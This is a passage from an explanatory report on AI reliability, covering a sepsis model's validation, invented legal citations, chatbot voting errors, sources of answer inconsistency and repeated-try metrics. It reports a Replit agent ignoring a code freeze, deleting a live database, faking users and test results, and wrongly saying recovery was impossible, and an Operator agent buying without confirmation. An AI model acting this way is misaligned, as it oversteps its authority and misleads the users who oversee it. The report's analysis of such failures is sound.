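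Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared the scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They used a threshold within the range that Epic recommended. Their counts give this table:

| | Patient developed sepsis | Patient did not |
|---|---|---|
| Score high enough for an alert | 843 | 6,128 |
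| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The program missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were for patients who developed sepsis, so staff would have had to investigate about eight patients to find one case. Some of the correct alerts would also have added little, because doctors were often already treating the patient. Only 183 of the 843 correct alerts were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

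Overall accuracy is almost useless here because sepsis is uncommon. The program classified about 80% of the stays in the table correctly. A program that never gave an alert would have classified about 93% correctly while missing every case of sepsis.

Wong and colleagues also calculated how often the program scored a patient with sepsis above a patient without it. It did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and between 76% and 83% in Epic's own figures. Hospitals had been relying on Epic's figures, and it took an outside team with access to its own patients' records to find the difference. The study counted missed cases rather than deaths, so it does not show how many patients were harmed.

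Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the adjustments a hospital should make before using the program, and that its purpose was to catch patients whom doctors might otherwise miss. The first objection has some merit, because a different threshold would have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms. But it would not have changed how well the scores separated the two groups of patients, which was the weaker result. In 2022, Epic released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The figures in the table apply only to the original version.

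### Court cases that never existed

In December 2023, a jury in Clayton County, Georgia, convicted Hannah Payne of murder. She asked for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, the assistant district attorney who opposed the request, used AI software to draft her briefs and a proposed order for the judge to sign. Judges often ask a lawyer on one side to draft an order, which the judge then edits.

Some of the cases the software cited did not exist, and others did not support the point at issue. The judge signed the order in September 2025 with nine such citations in it, according to the state supreme court's ruling in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, available on FindLaw. Leslie later identified 12 more in her briefs to the trial court and withdrew nine from her brief to the supreme court. She admitted that she had not checked any of the software's citations.

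Several people could have caught the errors earlier. Law&Crime's *Appeal of murder conviction thrown into turmoil over citations to 'nonexistent cases'* found that the final order was four pages shorter than the prosecutor's draft but had the same number of citations. Payne's own lawyer, Andrew Fleischman, had not noticed the errors either. He told the court that he sometimes doesn't read all the cases his opponent cites, and apologized. Chief Justice Nels Peterson finally raised the matter during oral argument in March 2026.

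A false citation is one of the easier AI errors to check, since anyone with access to a legal database can look up the case. Nobody did so for six months, evidently because the case names were convincing enough.

In May 2026, the supreme court barred Leslie from appearing before it for six months and ordered her to take 12 extra hours of legal education. It also cancelled the trial judge's order and told the judge to write a new one without help from either side's lawyers. The supreme court judges wrote that the affair had "sidetracked" them from deciding Payne's appeal. The ruling did not address whether Payne deserved a new trial, and she may have been harmed most because she had to wait longer for an answer.

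AI-generated citations have led to sanctions against lawyers all over the United States. CNA's *AI errors in US murder case lead to discipline for Georgia prosecutor* notes that the Georgia case was unusual because the lawyer was a prosecutor and the false citations ended up in a judge's decision, which has an authority that a lawyer's brief lacks.

The court said that lawyers may use AI responsibly but must check their citations, as its rules already required, and it urged trial judges to review proposed orders with AI in mind. The district attorney apologized and changed her office's policies, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (2026). In October, the superior court in nearby Cherokee County began requiring lawyers to disclose any use of AI in a filing, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now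 requiring AI disclaimers* (2026).

Such penalties have not ended the problem. In November 2026, Ohio's supreme court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had neglected clients and been dishonest about citing four invented cases, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

### A deleted database

In the earlier cases, a person had to act on the software's output before it had any effect, but an AI agent can act directly. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, an online service whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had told the agent to freeze all changes.

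The agent deleted the app's live production database. It held records on more than 1,000 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, according to BBC Science Focus' *7 ways we're trusting AI too much*. The agent had also created fake user profiles and false test results, which hid the app's condition from Lemkin.

When asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the severity of its error at 95 out of 100. Newspapers widely quoted this as a confession. But the agent generates explanations the way it generates other text, by predicting what fits, so its statement is poor evidence about why it ran the command. The records of its commands are much better evidence.

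The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. Lemkin tried anyway and later reported that the restore had worked. This limited the lasting damage, but if he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and apologized. The company began to separate the database that an agent uses during development from the live one. This separation protects the live database even if the agent fails to follow instructions, because the agent has no access to it.

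In a smaller incident earlier that year, an agent also skipped a step meant to keep its user in control. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs for delivery. Rabanser and colleagues recount that the agent bought some for $31.43 without asking him to confirm, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before any purchase.

### Wrong deadlines for voters

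Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven AI services the sort of questions voters ask. The seven were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two features of Google's search engine. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The researchers thought 5.9% of answers could mislead someone, for example by making them miss a deadline.

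The result depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about one voting question in three, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. If all seven services answered the same number of these questions, the other four must have had an average error rate of about 7%. Few of the services were therefore close to the overall rate of 13.9%.

In one example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Dates that are too late can make voters miss the deadline, which is worse than making them register earlier than necessary. The researchers noticed the error because they could check the answer against the official dates. Nobody knows how many voters acted on such an answer, and those who did may have blamed themselves.

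Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections and was still testing them. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface rather than the website. If so, that would be a serious flaw, because the test would have described a product that voters do not use. The nonprofit says it compared Claude's answers through both routes and got similar results, but that comparison was an internal study.

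New York City had a related problem with a chatbot it launched in October 2023 to advise businesses. Rabanser and colleagues report that the chatbot consistently gave illegal advice, and that ten journalists who asked it the same question got differing answers, all of them wrong. A shop owner who asks once sees a single confident answer, without the warning sign that the journalists got by comparing theirs.

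ChatGPT and Gemini also gave inconsistent advice during Hungary's 2026 parliamentary election. They sometimes recommended different parties when researchers gave them the same information again, according to Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections*.

### What incident reports leave out

A single incident can prove that something is possible. After Replit's agent deleted the database, it was clear that an instruction was not enough to prevent this, and the company did not need to know how often such deletions happen before it separated the databases. But incidents are very weak evidence of how often a system fails, because successes, such as legal briefs with correct citations, go unreported.

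The number of public reports depends on four things:

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures noticed × share of those made public

Suppose people use a system a million times and 100 failures become public. If every failure becomes public, the failure rate is 0.01%. If people notice one failure in ten and publicize one in ten of those, there were 10,000 failures and the rate is 1%. Outsiders usually don't know what share of failures becomes public or how many times people used the system, so they can't calculate the failure rate from the reports. A rise in reports might mean that the system is getting worse, that more people are using it or that journalists have become more interested.

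A lack of reports is ambiguous for the same reason. Ontario officials know of no patient harmed by an AI scribe, which is mildly reassuring. But someone has to notice the harm, trace it to the note and tell the authorities, and a doctor who never learns that a detail is missing can't report it.

Errors that make a good story are also more likely to be reported. Most coverage of AI scribes is about invented information, which is easier to notice and quote than an omission. But the testers in Ontario found that more of the scribes left out important details (17) than invented information (nine), and Asgari and colleagues found an omission rate of 3.45%, more than twice the rate of inventions.

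Systematic tests avoid these problems because they count successes too. Their results do not all agree, because each test uses its own questions and its own definition of an error. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* describes a test of chatbots on the same US election by the company Forum AI, and Digital Trends reports one from Scotland by the research group Demos.

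| Test | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good, seven services, US | An answer on any election topic with a clear factual error | 5.1% |
| The same test | An answer about how to vote that is wrong or out of date | 13.9% |
| Demos, five services, Scotland | An answer with a factual error | 34.1% |
| Forum AI, eight models, US | An answer with at least one factual error | Almost 40% |

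The figures in the first and last rows differ by a factor of almost eight, although both describe chatbots' answers about the same election. Someone choosing a chatbot would need to know which test had questions most like their own. Still, each figure is a share of a known number of answers, and no collection of incidents can provide such a share.

Scientists knew from 2004 that Excel could spoil the gene names in a list, but for 12 years they had no good estimate of how many published lists it had spoiled. Ziemann and colleagues could provide one because they searched every file they could obtain from the 18 journals, including the great majority that had no errors.

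## Why do capable models fail on easy inputs and change their answers?

Changing an answer and getting it wrong are separate faults. A language model can change its answer because of chance, rounding, the wording of the question or a new version of the software. It can also be wrong every time it is asked, because its training data lacked the answer or because it cannot make out details in a picture. Developers' own tests make the problem worse by rewarding confident guesses.

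Models that get better at hard problems can still have these faults. *Technical Performance*, part of a survey of AI by the Stanford University institute HAI, reports that the best models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test built to be hard for AI. But in July 2026, the best of six leading models solved only 10.6% of a set of picture puzzles that take people about half a minute each.

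### Drawing the next word at random

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every token it could add. Autocorrect chooses the most likely option, but a chatbot usually picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities. This makes its writing less repetitive, but the same question can get different answers.

A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance is involved. If a token has probability p and the temperature is T, the software calculates

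new probability = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

The table applies this to three tokens with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

| Temperature | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The formula doesn't work at a temperature of zero, so the software simply takes the likeliest token.

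In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Presumably no date had a high probability, so random drawing produced a different one each time.

Lowering the temperature makes answers more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Suppose the right answer is a single token with a 40% probability, and one wrong answer has the other 60%. At a temperature of 1, the model is right four times in ten. At zero, it is wrong every time. If the probabilities were swapped, it would be right every time at zero. Getting the same answer ten times at temperature zero is therefore almost no evidence that the answer is true.

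### Rounding that depends on other users

Models often give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, when the answer should always be the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces these differences to rounding.

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 has no effect either. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. A language model performs a huge number of additions for every token.

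A service processes several users' requests together in a *batch*, and its software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the service is, so other people's requests can change the rounding in a user's answer. Many engineers had blamed the chips, which run thousands of calculations in parallel and may finish them in an unpredictable order. But when Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times on one chip, the results were identical.

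The effect is usually tiny, but it can decide which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and all the later text builds on that choice. The lab asked Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of the city. The experiment did not measure how often rounding turns a right answer into a wrong one.

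The lab rewrote the calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The method is slower, though. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 seconds after some improvements. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted the method the same month. Most people who chat with a model would not want to wait longer for identical answers, which are more useful to an engineer who has to reproduce an error before fixing it.

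### Different words for the same request

A language model processes "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as different inputs and calculates a separate set of probabilities for each. Training on many phrasings makes the results more similar but doesn't guarantee that they match.

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that the accuracy of two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, fell by 6 to 10 percentage points when science questions were reworded. Some answers also changed from wrong to right, so more answers changed than the drop in accuracy suggests.

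Rewording can also matter within a conversation. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers followed up a question with slightly reworded versions of it. Accuracy fell by an average of 15.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku on mathematics problems and by about 3% for GPT-4o on a test of general knowledge, though both models were already old by then.

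Stronger models seem to be less affected by changes in the prompt. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 97% to 99% of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, whether they had no extra instructions, instructions to act as an expert or a strict answer format. This is a fairly easy test of robustness, because the questions stayed the same. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, reworded its questions and found no reliable change in the overall behavior of four models across 262 prompts, although individual decisions could have changed in both directions and cancelled out.

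That study also checked its paraphrases more carefully. A model rewrote 285 prompts, two other models checked whether each rewrite kept the meaning and read naturally, and the researchers then dropped 23. Without such a check, researchers may blame a model for changing its answer when the paraphrase has changed the question.

Wording still has a large effect on open-ended requests. *AlienBench* (2026) used six wordings to ask models to describe a creature from another planet, and scored the descriptions for novelty. Claude Opus 5.5's average score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 across the wordings, and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.13 to 5.07. Each new wording got only ten responses per model, so chance may explain part of the spread. The differences also aren't errors, since no description of an alien is wrong. But requests for advice or a summary are open-ended too, and a user might get a quite different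 answer by phrasing one another way.

Users can protect themselves by asking an important question in several ways and comparing the answers. Testers can do the same on a larger scale. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested models on several wordings of each question, typically seven to ten, to separate the questions a model can sometimes answer from those it answers dependably.

### Changes between versions

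Developers often replace a model with a newer one, which makes different mistakes because it was trained differently. Even an unchanged model can produce slightly different numbers on a new chip or with updated software, as Thinking Machines Lab points out. The user may see no sign of the change, as when Google Sheets began converting gene names to dates.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) uses "drift" to mean distance from an expert's answer. In the study, 47 volunteers put 62 questions to ten chatbots and rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how faithfully it matched the expert's. The volunteers collected all the answers between December 2025 and February 2026, with no earlier versions for comparison. The study therefore has no evidence about change over time, which the paper lists as a topic for future work.

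It is also a doubtful measure of quality. On a scale where 0% is a perfect match and random ratings would average 50%, Claude and Gemini scored 47% and 49%. The other eight, including ChatGPT, scored 78% to 81%, much worse than random. The most likely explanation is that the volunteers marked good answers down for differing from the expert's, a possibility that Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers hid the chatbots' names during the rating, but each volunteer had pasted every question into every chatbot and might have recognized the answers. The volunteers were also unpaid and spent about 60 hours each on the work, which may have made them rate less carefully.

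*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the later GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model had slightly higher accuracy, but it answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. A company that switched to GPT-5-mini and checked only accuracy would have seen a small decline and missed the large drop in errors.

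Some developers let customers stay on a fixed version for a while. When a developer withdraws that version, customers need to rerun their own tests and should count wrong answers and refusals separately.

### Unfamiliar inputs and rare facts

A model learns patterns from examples, so it tends to do worse on inputs that differ from them. Engineers call this mismatch *distribution shift*. Kalai and colleagues (2025) suggest that some models might fail on "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" because such questions are rare in the training data, but they did not test this. Google did measure such an effect in its keyboard experiment, where the language model reduced errors in English phrases but increased them in random strings. Whisper's tendency to invent speech in recordings that have none may be a similar failure.

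Facts can be rare too. A model can learn spelling patterns from other words, but it cannot work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. If it has not learned the date, it can only guess or decline to answer.

Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how often this happens. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, there is a roughly 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a new species. In the same way, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data indicates how many other facts are missing from it. Under simplified assumptions, the researchers prove that, with at least 99% probability,

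error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts that appear exactly once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match the training text. For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20%, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the model will get at least 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% = 18% of birthdays wrong, even if every date in the training data is correct.

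The theorem explains why models seldom get widely repeated facts wrong, such as Einstein's birthday. It doesn't explain every invented fact. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though published titles usually have several mentions online. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a worse way to store titles than a database.

The result applies to *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A finished product doesn't have to invent birthdays, because it can look up the date or reply that it doesn't know. In the formula, a model that never errs has a large δ because it no longer imitates its training text so closely.

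### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train models further to make them more helpful and accurate. To some extent they also use this stage to teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that says "I don't know" when it is unsure. Of ten influential tests that researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave very little. Developers use such scores to decide which models to release and how to train the next ones.

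The researchers propose deducting L points for a wrong answer and stating the penalty in the question. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the probability of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of three points. The same rule determines when autocorrect should replace a word, if a right replacement has a benefit of 1 and a wrong one has a harm of L.

In a 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with a penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty of one point, the score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. Stating that penalty in the question raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 18 points per 100 questions and Grok 4's from 2 to 22, while the other two models gained less. But when the penalty was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they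 had answered nothing.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole explanation. They argue that a transformer, the design behind today's main language models, has no record of what it knows and can only continue a text plausibly. In their view, better incentives change the style of the answers, and only an outside fact checker can stop the model from making things up. Their evidence is mostly their own earlier work, in which a program checked claims against a structured database and blocked any that failed. Such a checker can prevent false answers on subjects its database covers, but that doesn't show that incentives are useless.

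The SimpleQA results count against their stronger claim. GPT-5 got 49% of the questions right and 44% wrong, for a score of 5. If it had responded to the penalty by declining half the questions at random, its score would have fallen to about 2.5. Instead, its score rose to 18, so it must have declined mainly questions it would have gotten wrong. Something in its calculations tracks the difference between right and wrong answers, whether or not that should be called knowledge. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites earlier research in which larger models could estimate fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice questions were right.

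Other researchers argue that some errors are unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale* describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can give the correct output for every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* acknowledges that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but says a model can decline those questions. The two positions are compatible, because a model that declines a question fails to give the correct answer without stating a false one.

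Kalai and colleagues blame both missing knowledge and bad incentives but don't measure how much each contributes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes this criticism and tries to separate the two by comparing questions that have an obscure but real answer with questions that have none. Later training has another problem besides incentives. *The System Hallucination Scale* notes that human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can reward flattery over truth.

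The incentive argument convincingly explains why models give confident guesses when they lack an answer, but not why they lack it. A model that guesses less often may still lack most answers.

### Pictures that need a second look

Some failures have little to do with missing facts. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduced ActiveVision, a set of 85 picture puzzles of 17 kinds. Typical tasks include counting the closed loops in a tangle of rope, finding where a path through a maze leads, and identifying which shapes differ between two panels. Three people solved an average of 96.1% of the puzzles. The table gives the scores of six models, three of which the researchers also tested as agents that could write and run their own image-processing code.

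| | Without tools | With code tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.2% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.9% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.7% | Not tested |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% |

There seem to be no published scores for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which may do better.

People look back at a picture many times while solving a puzzle like these, whereas a model converts the picture into a fixed series of tokens once and then reasons from them. Zhang and colleagues think the models fail because they do not keep returning to this visual information as they reason. A simpler possibility is that the conversion loses details the puzzle depends on, and the scores alone cannot rule that out.

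When the models miscounted objects, they counted too few, and they missed a larger share in more crowded pictures. When they had to follow a line, they usually went wrong within the first step or two. When they had to find differences between panels, they mostly reported none. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 solved 2 of the 85 puzzles, and it did just as well without the pictures.

Extra reasoning helped very little. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased the score from 2.4% to 10.6% and made each puzzle almost 100 times as expensive. Code helped more, especially with comparing shapes, but it was unreliable on realistic textures. One agent's program classified cracks between cobblestones as part of a drawing, and the agent counted 12 enclosed areas instead of 10. Another program classified a shadowed hedge as a maze corridor. The mistake was obvious in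 the image the program produced, but the agent missed it. The agents took 12 to 15 minutes per puzzle.

The ranking of the models is uncertain because there were only five puzzles of each kind, but the gap between 10.6% and 96.1% is far too large to be chance. The researchers chose puzzles that are hard to describe in words and used computer-generated pictures, so the scores do not measure how often a model misreads an ordinary photograph. Scoring was also strict: a count of 11 instead of 12 received no credit.

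### Easy for whom?

People find these puzzles easy because they solve them mostly by sight, without conscious effort, and find advanced mathematics hard because it takes years to learn and few people study it. Neither reason applies to a language model, which can train on more mathematics than anyone could read but has never had to find its way along a path.

Counting letters is another task that is much easier for people. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is one, but in ten trials it answered two or three, and some other models gave answers as high as seven. A person sees eight letters, but the model receives a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, and must have learned which letters each token contains.

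DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, got the question right by spelling the word out and checking each letter. Reasoning worked here because the model could write out the hidden letters as text and work from that. A tangle of rope is harder to write out, which may be why reasoning did so little for ActiveVision scores.

A model's high score on a hard test is weak evidence about an easy task that the test did not include. We can reasonably expect someone who does research mathematics to be able to count, because people learn to count first, but a model's skills do not build on one another in the same order.

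### When asking again helps

As with the hospital's dosing systems, asking a model the same question twice can reveal an error only if the two answers differ. If a model gives several wrong answers with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, and the two runs are independent, the chance that both give the same wrong answer is

q₁² + q₂² + …

Asking a model the same question twice usually exposes a guess if the model spreads its guesses evenly over ten wrong birthdays, because the two answers will match only 10% of the time. If it is counting the Ds in a word and answers "two" half the time and "three" the other half, the answers will match 50% of the time. If it gives one wrong answer 90% of the time, both answers will be that wrong answer 81% of the time.

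A 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues suggests how common each kind of error is. They had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice and decline if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Their published scores imply the following shares of right and wrong answers.

| | Wrong, asked once | Wrong, asked twice | Right, asked once | Right, asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 71% | 61% |
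| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 49% | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 49% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 37% | 34% |

Asking twice removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models, along with some right ones, but only a third of Claude's wrong answers. Claude had already declined to answer about 33% of the questions when asked once, and these may have included many of the questions on which its answers would have varied.

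The remaining errors were mostly ones that the model repeated. Asking a third time would catch some of them, but not those where the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Taking the most common of many answers has the same weakness, since it helps only when the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one.

To catch an error, repetition also has to vary whatever caused it. At temperature zero, two runs will usually agree whether they are right or wrong. A model that fails on one phrasing may keep failing until someone rephrases the question, and an error introduced by a new version shows up only when someone compares it with the old one. Even a different model may not help with a crowded picture. All six models in the ActiveVision test tended to count too few objects, so a second model could easily appear to confirm the first one's mistake.

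## How is reliability measured, and how do current models score?

Researchers measure reliability by giving a system the same task several times, or by changing details that should not matter, and counting how often it still succeeds. The best models of late 2026 get nearly every simple question right on a single try, but they do less well when they have to be right on every repeated try. Agents that take many steps sometimes finish a task on one run and fail it on the next.

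### At least once or every time

Researchers call accuracy on a single try *pass@1*. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k of them do. If every try has the same probability p of success and the tries are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The table applies these formulas to a model that succeeds on 90% of tries.

| Number of tries | At least one succeeds | All succeed |
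|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 81% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| 16 | Over 99.99% | 18.5% |

Giving a model more tries raises its pass@k score, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and lowers its pass^k score, the chance that all k succeed. Which measure matters depends on whether anyone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can let a model try 100 times and keep a proof that passes, so pass@100 is the useful figure. A customer service agent gets one try with each customer, and its bad answers reach the customer, so pass^k is more useful. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with tau-bench, a test in which agents handle requests from simulated customers.

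Testers can't calculate pass^k from accuracy alone, because it also depends on how the errors are spread across tasks. If a model always fails the same 10% of tasks, as the hospital's System A always failed on children's doses, its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 90%. If it has a 10% chance of failing any task on any try, its pass@4 is 99.99% and its pass^4 is 65.6%. Real models usually fall between these extremes, so testers have to run each task repeatedly.

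Testers often run a task more than k times to get a steadier estimate of pass^k, the chance that a model gets all k tries right. Suppose a model gets five of six tries right. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six tries, and five of them include only right answers, so the estimate of pass^4 for that task is 5/15, or 33%.

### Sixteen right answers

Google DeepMind released a test of this kind, Humanity's First Exam, in November 2026. The name is a play on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test. Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions that cover 20 basic skills (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). In one question, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

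The questions come in 136 families of four. Each has one original question, the *seed*, and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. The models could not search the web or run code, so the results reflect the models themselves rather than their tools.

The main measure is *family pass^4*. A model gets credit for a family of four questions only if it answers all four correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers in total (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

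The published scores support this reading. With only one try at each question, a family would have four answers. A model with 96% accuracy gets 4% of its answers wrong, so it could fail at most 4 × 4% = 16% of families, even if every error fell in a different family. But Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the top five models, failed 19.5%, so the measure must count more than one try.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The table compares the results for the top five with what they would have been if all errors were independent.

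| | Right on one try | All 16 right | All 16 right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Top five models | 96% to 98% | 85.8% on average | 52% to 72% |

The top models scored much better than they would have if their errors were independent, so their errors must cluster in certain questions or families. Each model gave 3,264 answers, six per question, and Astra got about 72 wrong. If those errors had been scattered at random, they would have affected many more families.

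Still, on some questions, these models must have been right on some tries and wrong on others. All five solved every family at least once, and if they had always failed the same families, their family scores would have equaled their accuracy of 96% to 98%.

The gap was much wider for weaker models. Claude Fable 5.2 got all 16 answers right in 73.7% of families. The weakest model did so in only 18.6%, even though it solved nearly every family at least once, so judging it by its best attempts would hide how often it fails.

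Small differences between the top models mean little. With 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a margin of error of four or five percentage points.

Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, although only 316 of the exam's 544 questions (58%) include an image. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. Longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text, as in the ActiveVision puzzles.

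### Questions that models had already failed

Kelly and colleagues started with widely shared social media posts about elementary AI mistakes, used them to list basic skills, and wrote new questions to test each skill. They kept only questions that had already caused trouble, so the exam's scores are not failure rates for ordinary questions.

A question could become a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The researchers tested these five models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in May and June 2026. The question also had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a wrong answer had to look absurd coming from such a capable model.

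This filter removes most of the questions that models find easy. With five models and four tries each, a question has 20 chances to produce an error. If every model has a 99.9% chance of answering correctly on each try, the question passes the filter only 2% of the time. If that chance is 90%, the question passes 88% of the time.

Suppose a model always answers 9,900 of 10,000 everyday questions correctly and answers the other 100 correctly half the time. Its accuracy would be 99.5% in everyday use but 50% on a test made up of only those 100 questions.

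Google's exam is still useful, mainly for finding faults, which developers have to do before they can fix them. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes testing to discover faults from testing to assess reliability. The first needs questions that the system is likely to get wrong, and the second needs a realistic sample of what particular users will ask. The sample may expose fewer new faults but give better evidence of how the system will perform for those users.

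The filter also makes it harder to compare models. Some questions are in the exam because GPT-5.5 and the other four models failed them, while newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra played no part in the selection. A new model that was no better than GPT-5.5 overall would probably still score higher, so recent progress may look larger than it is.

People made mistakes on the exam too. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, and that their average accuracy was 90.8%, lower than the top models' accuracy on one try. If the raters' errors were independent, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. But they answered only once, so nobody knows how consistent they would have been, and a person who miscounts the mugs once may well count them correctly on the next three tries.

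### Agents on repeated runs

Humanity's First Exam consists of single questions, but agents have to get a series of steps right. Rojas points out that a small error rate adds up over many steps. If an agent gets 97% of steps right, its errors are independent and it never recovers from one, it will fail more than half of 23-step tasks. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail, and the evaluation group METR rates agents by the length of task they can complete.

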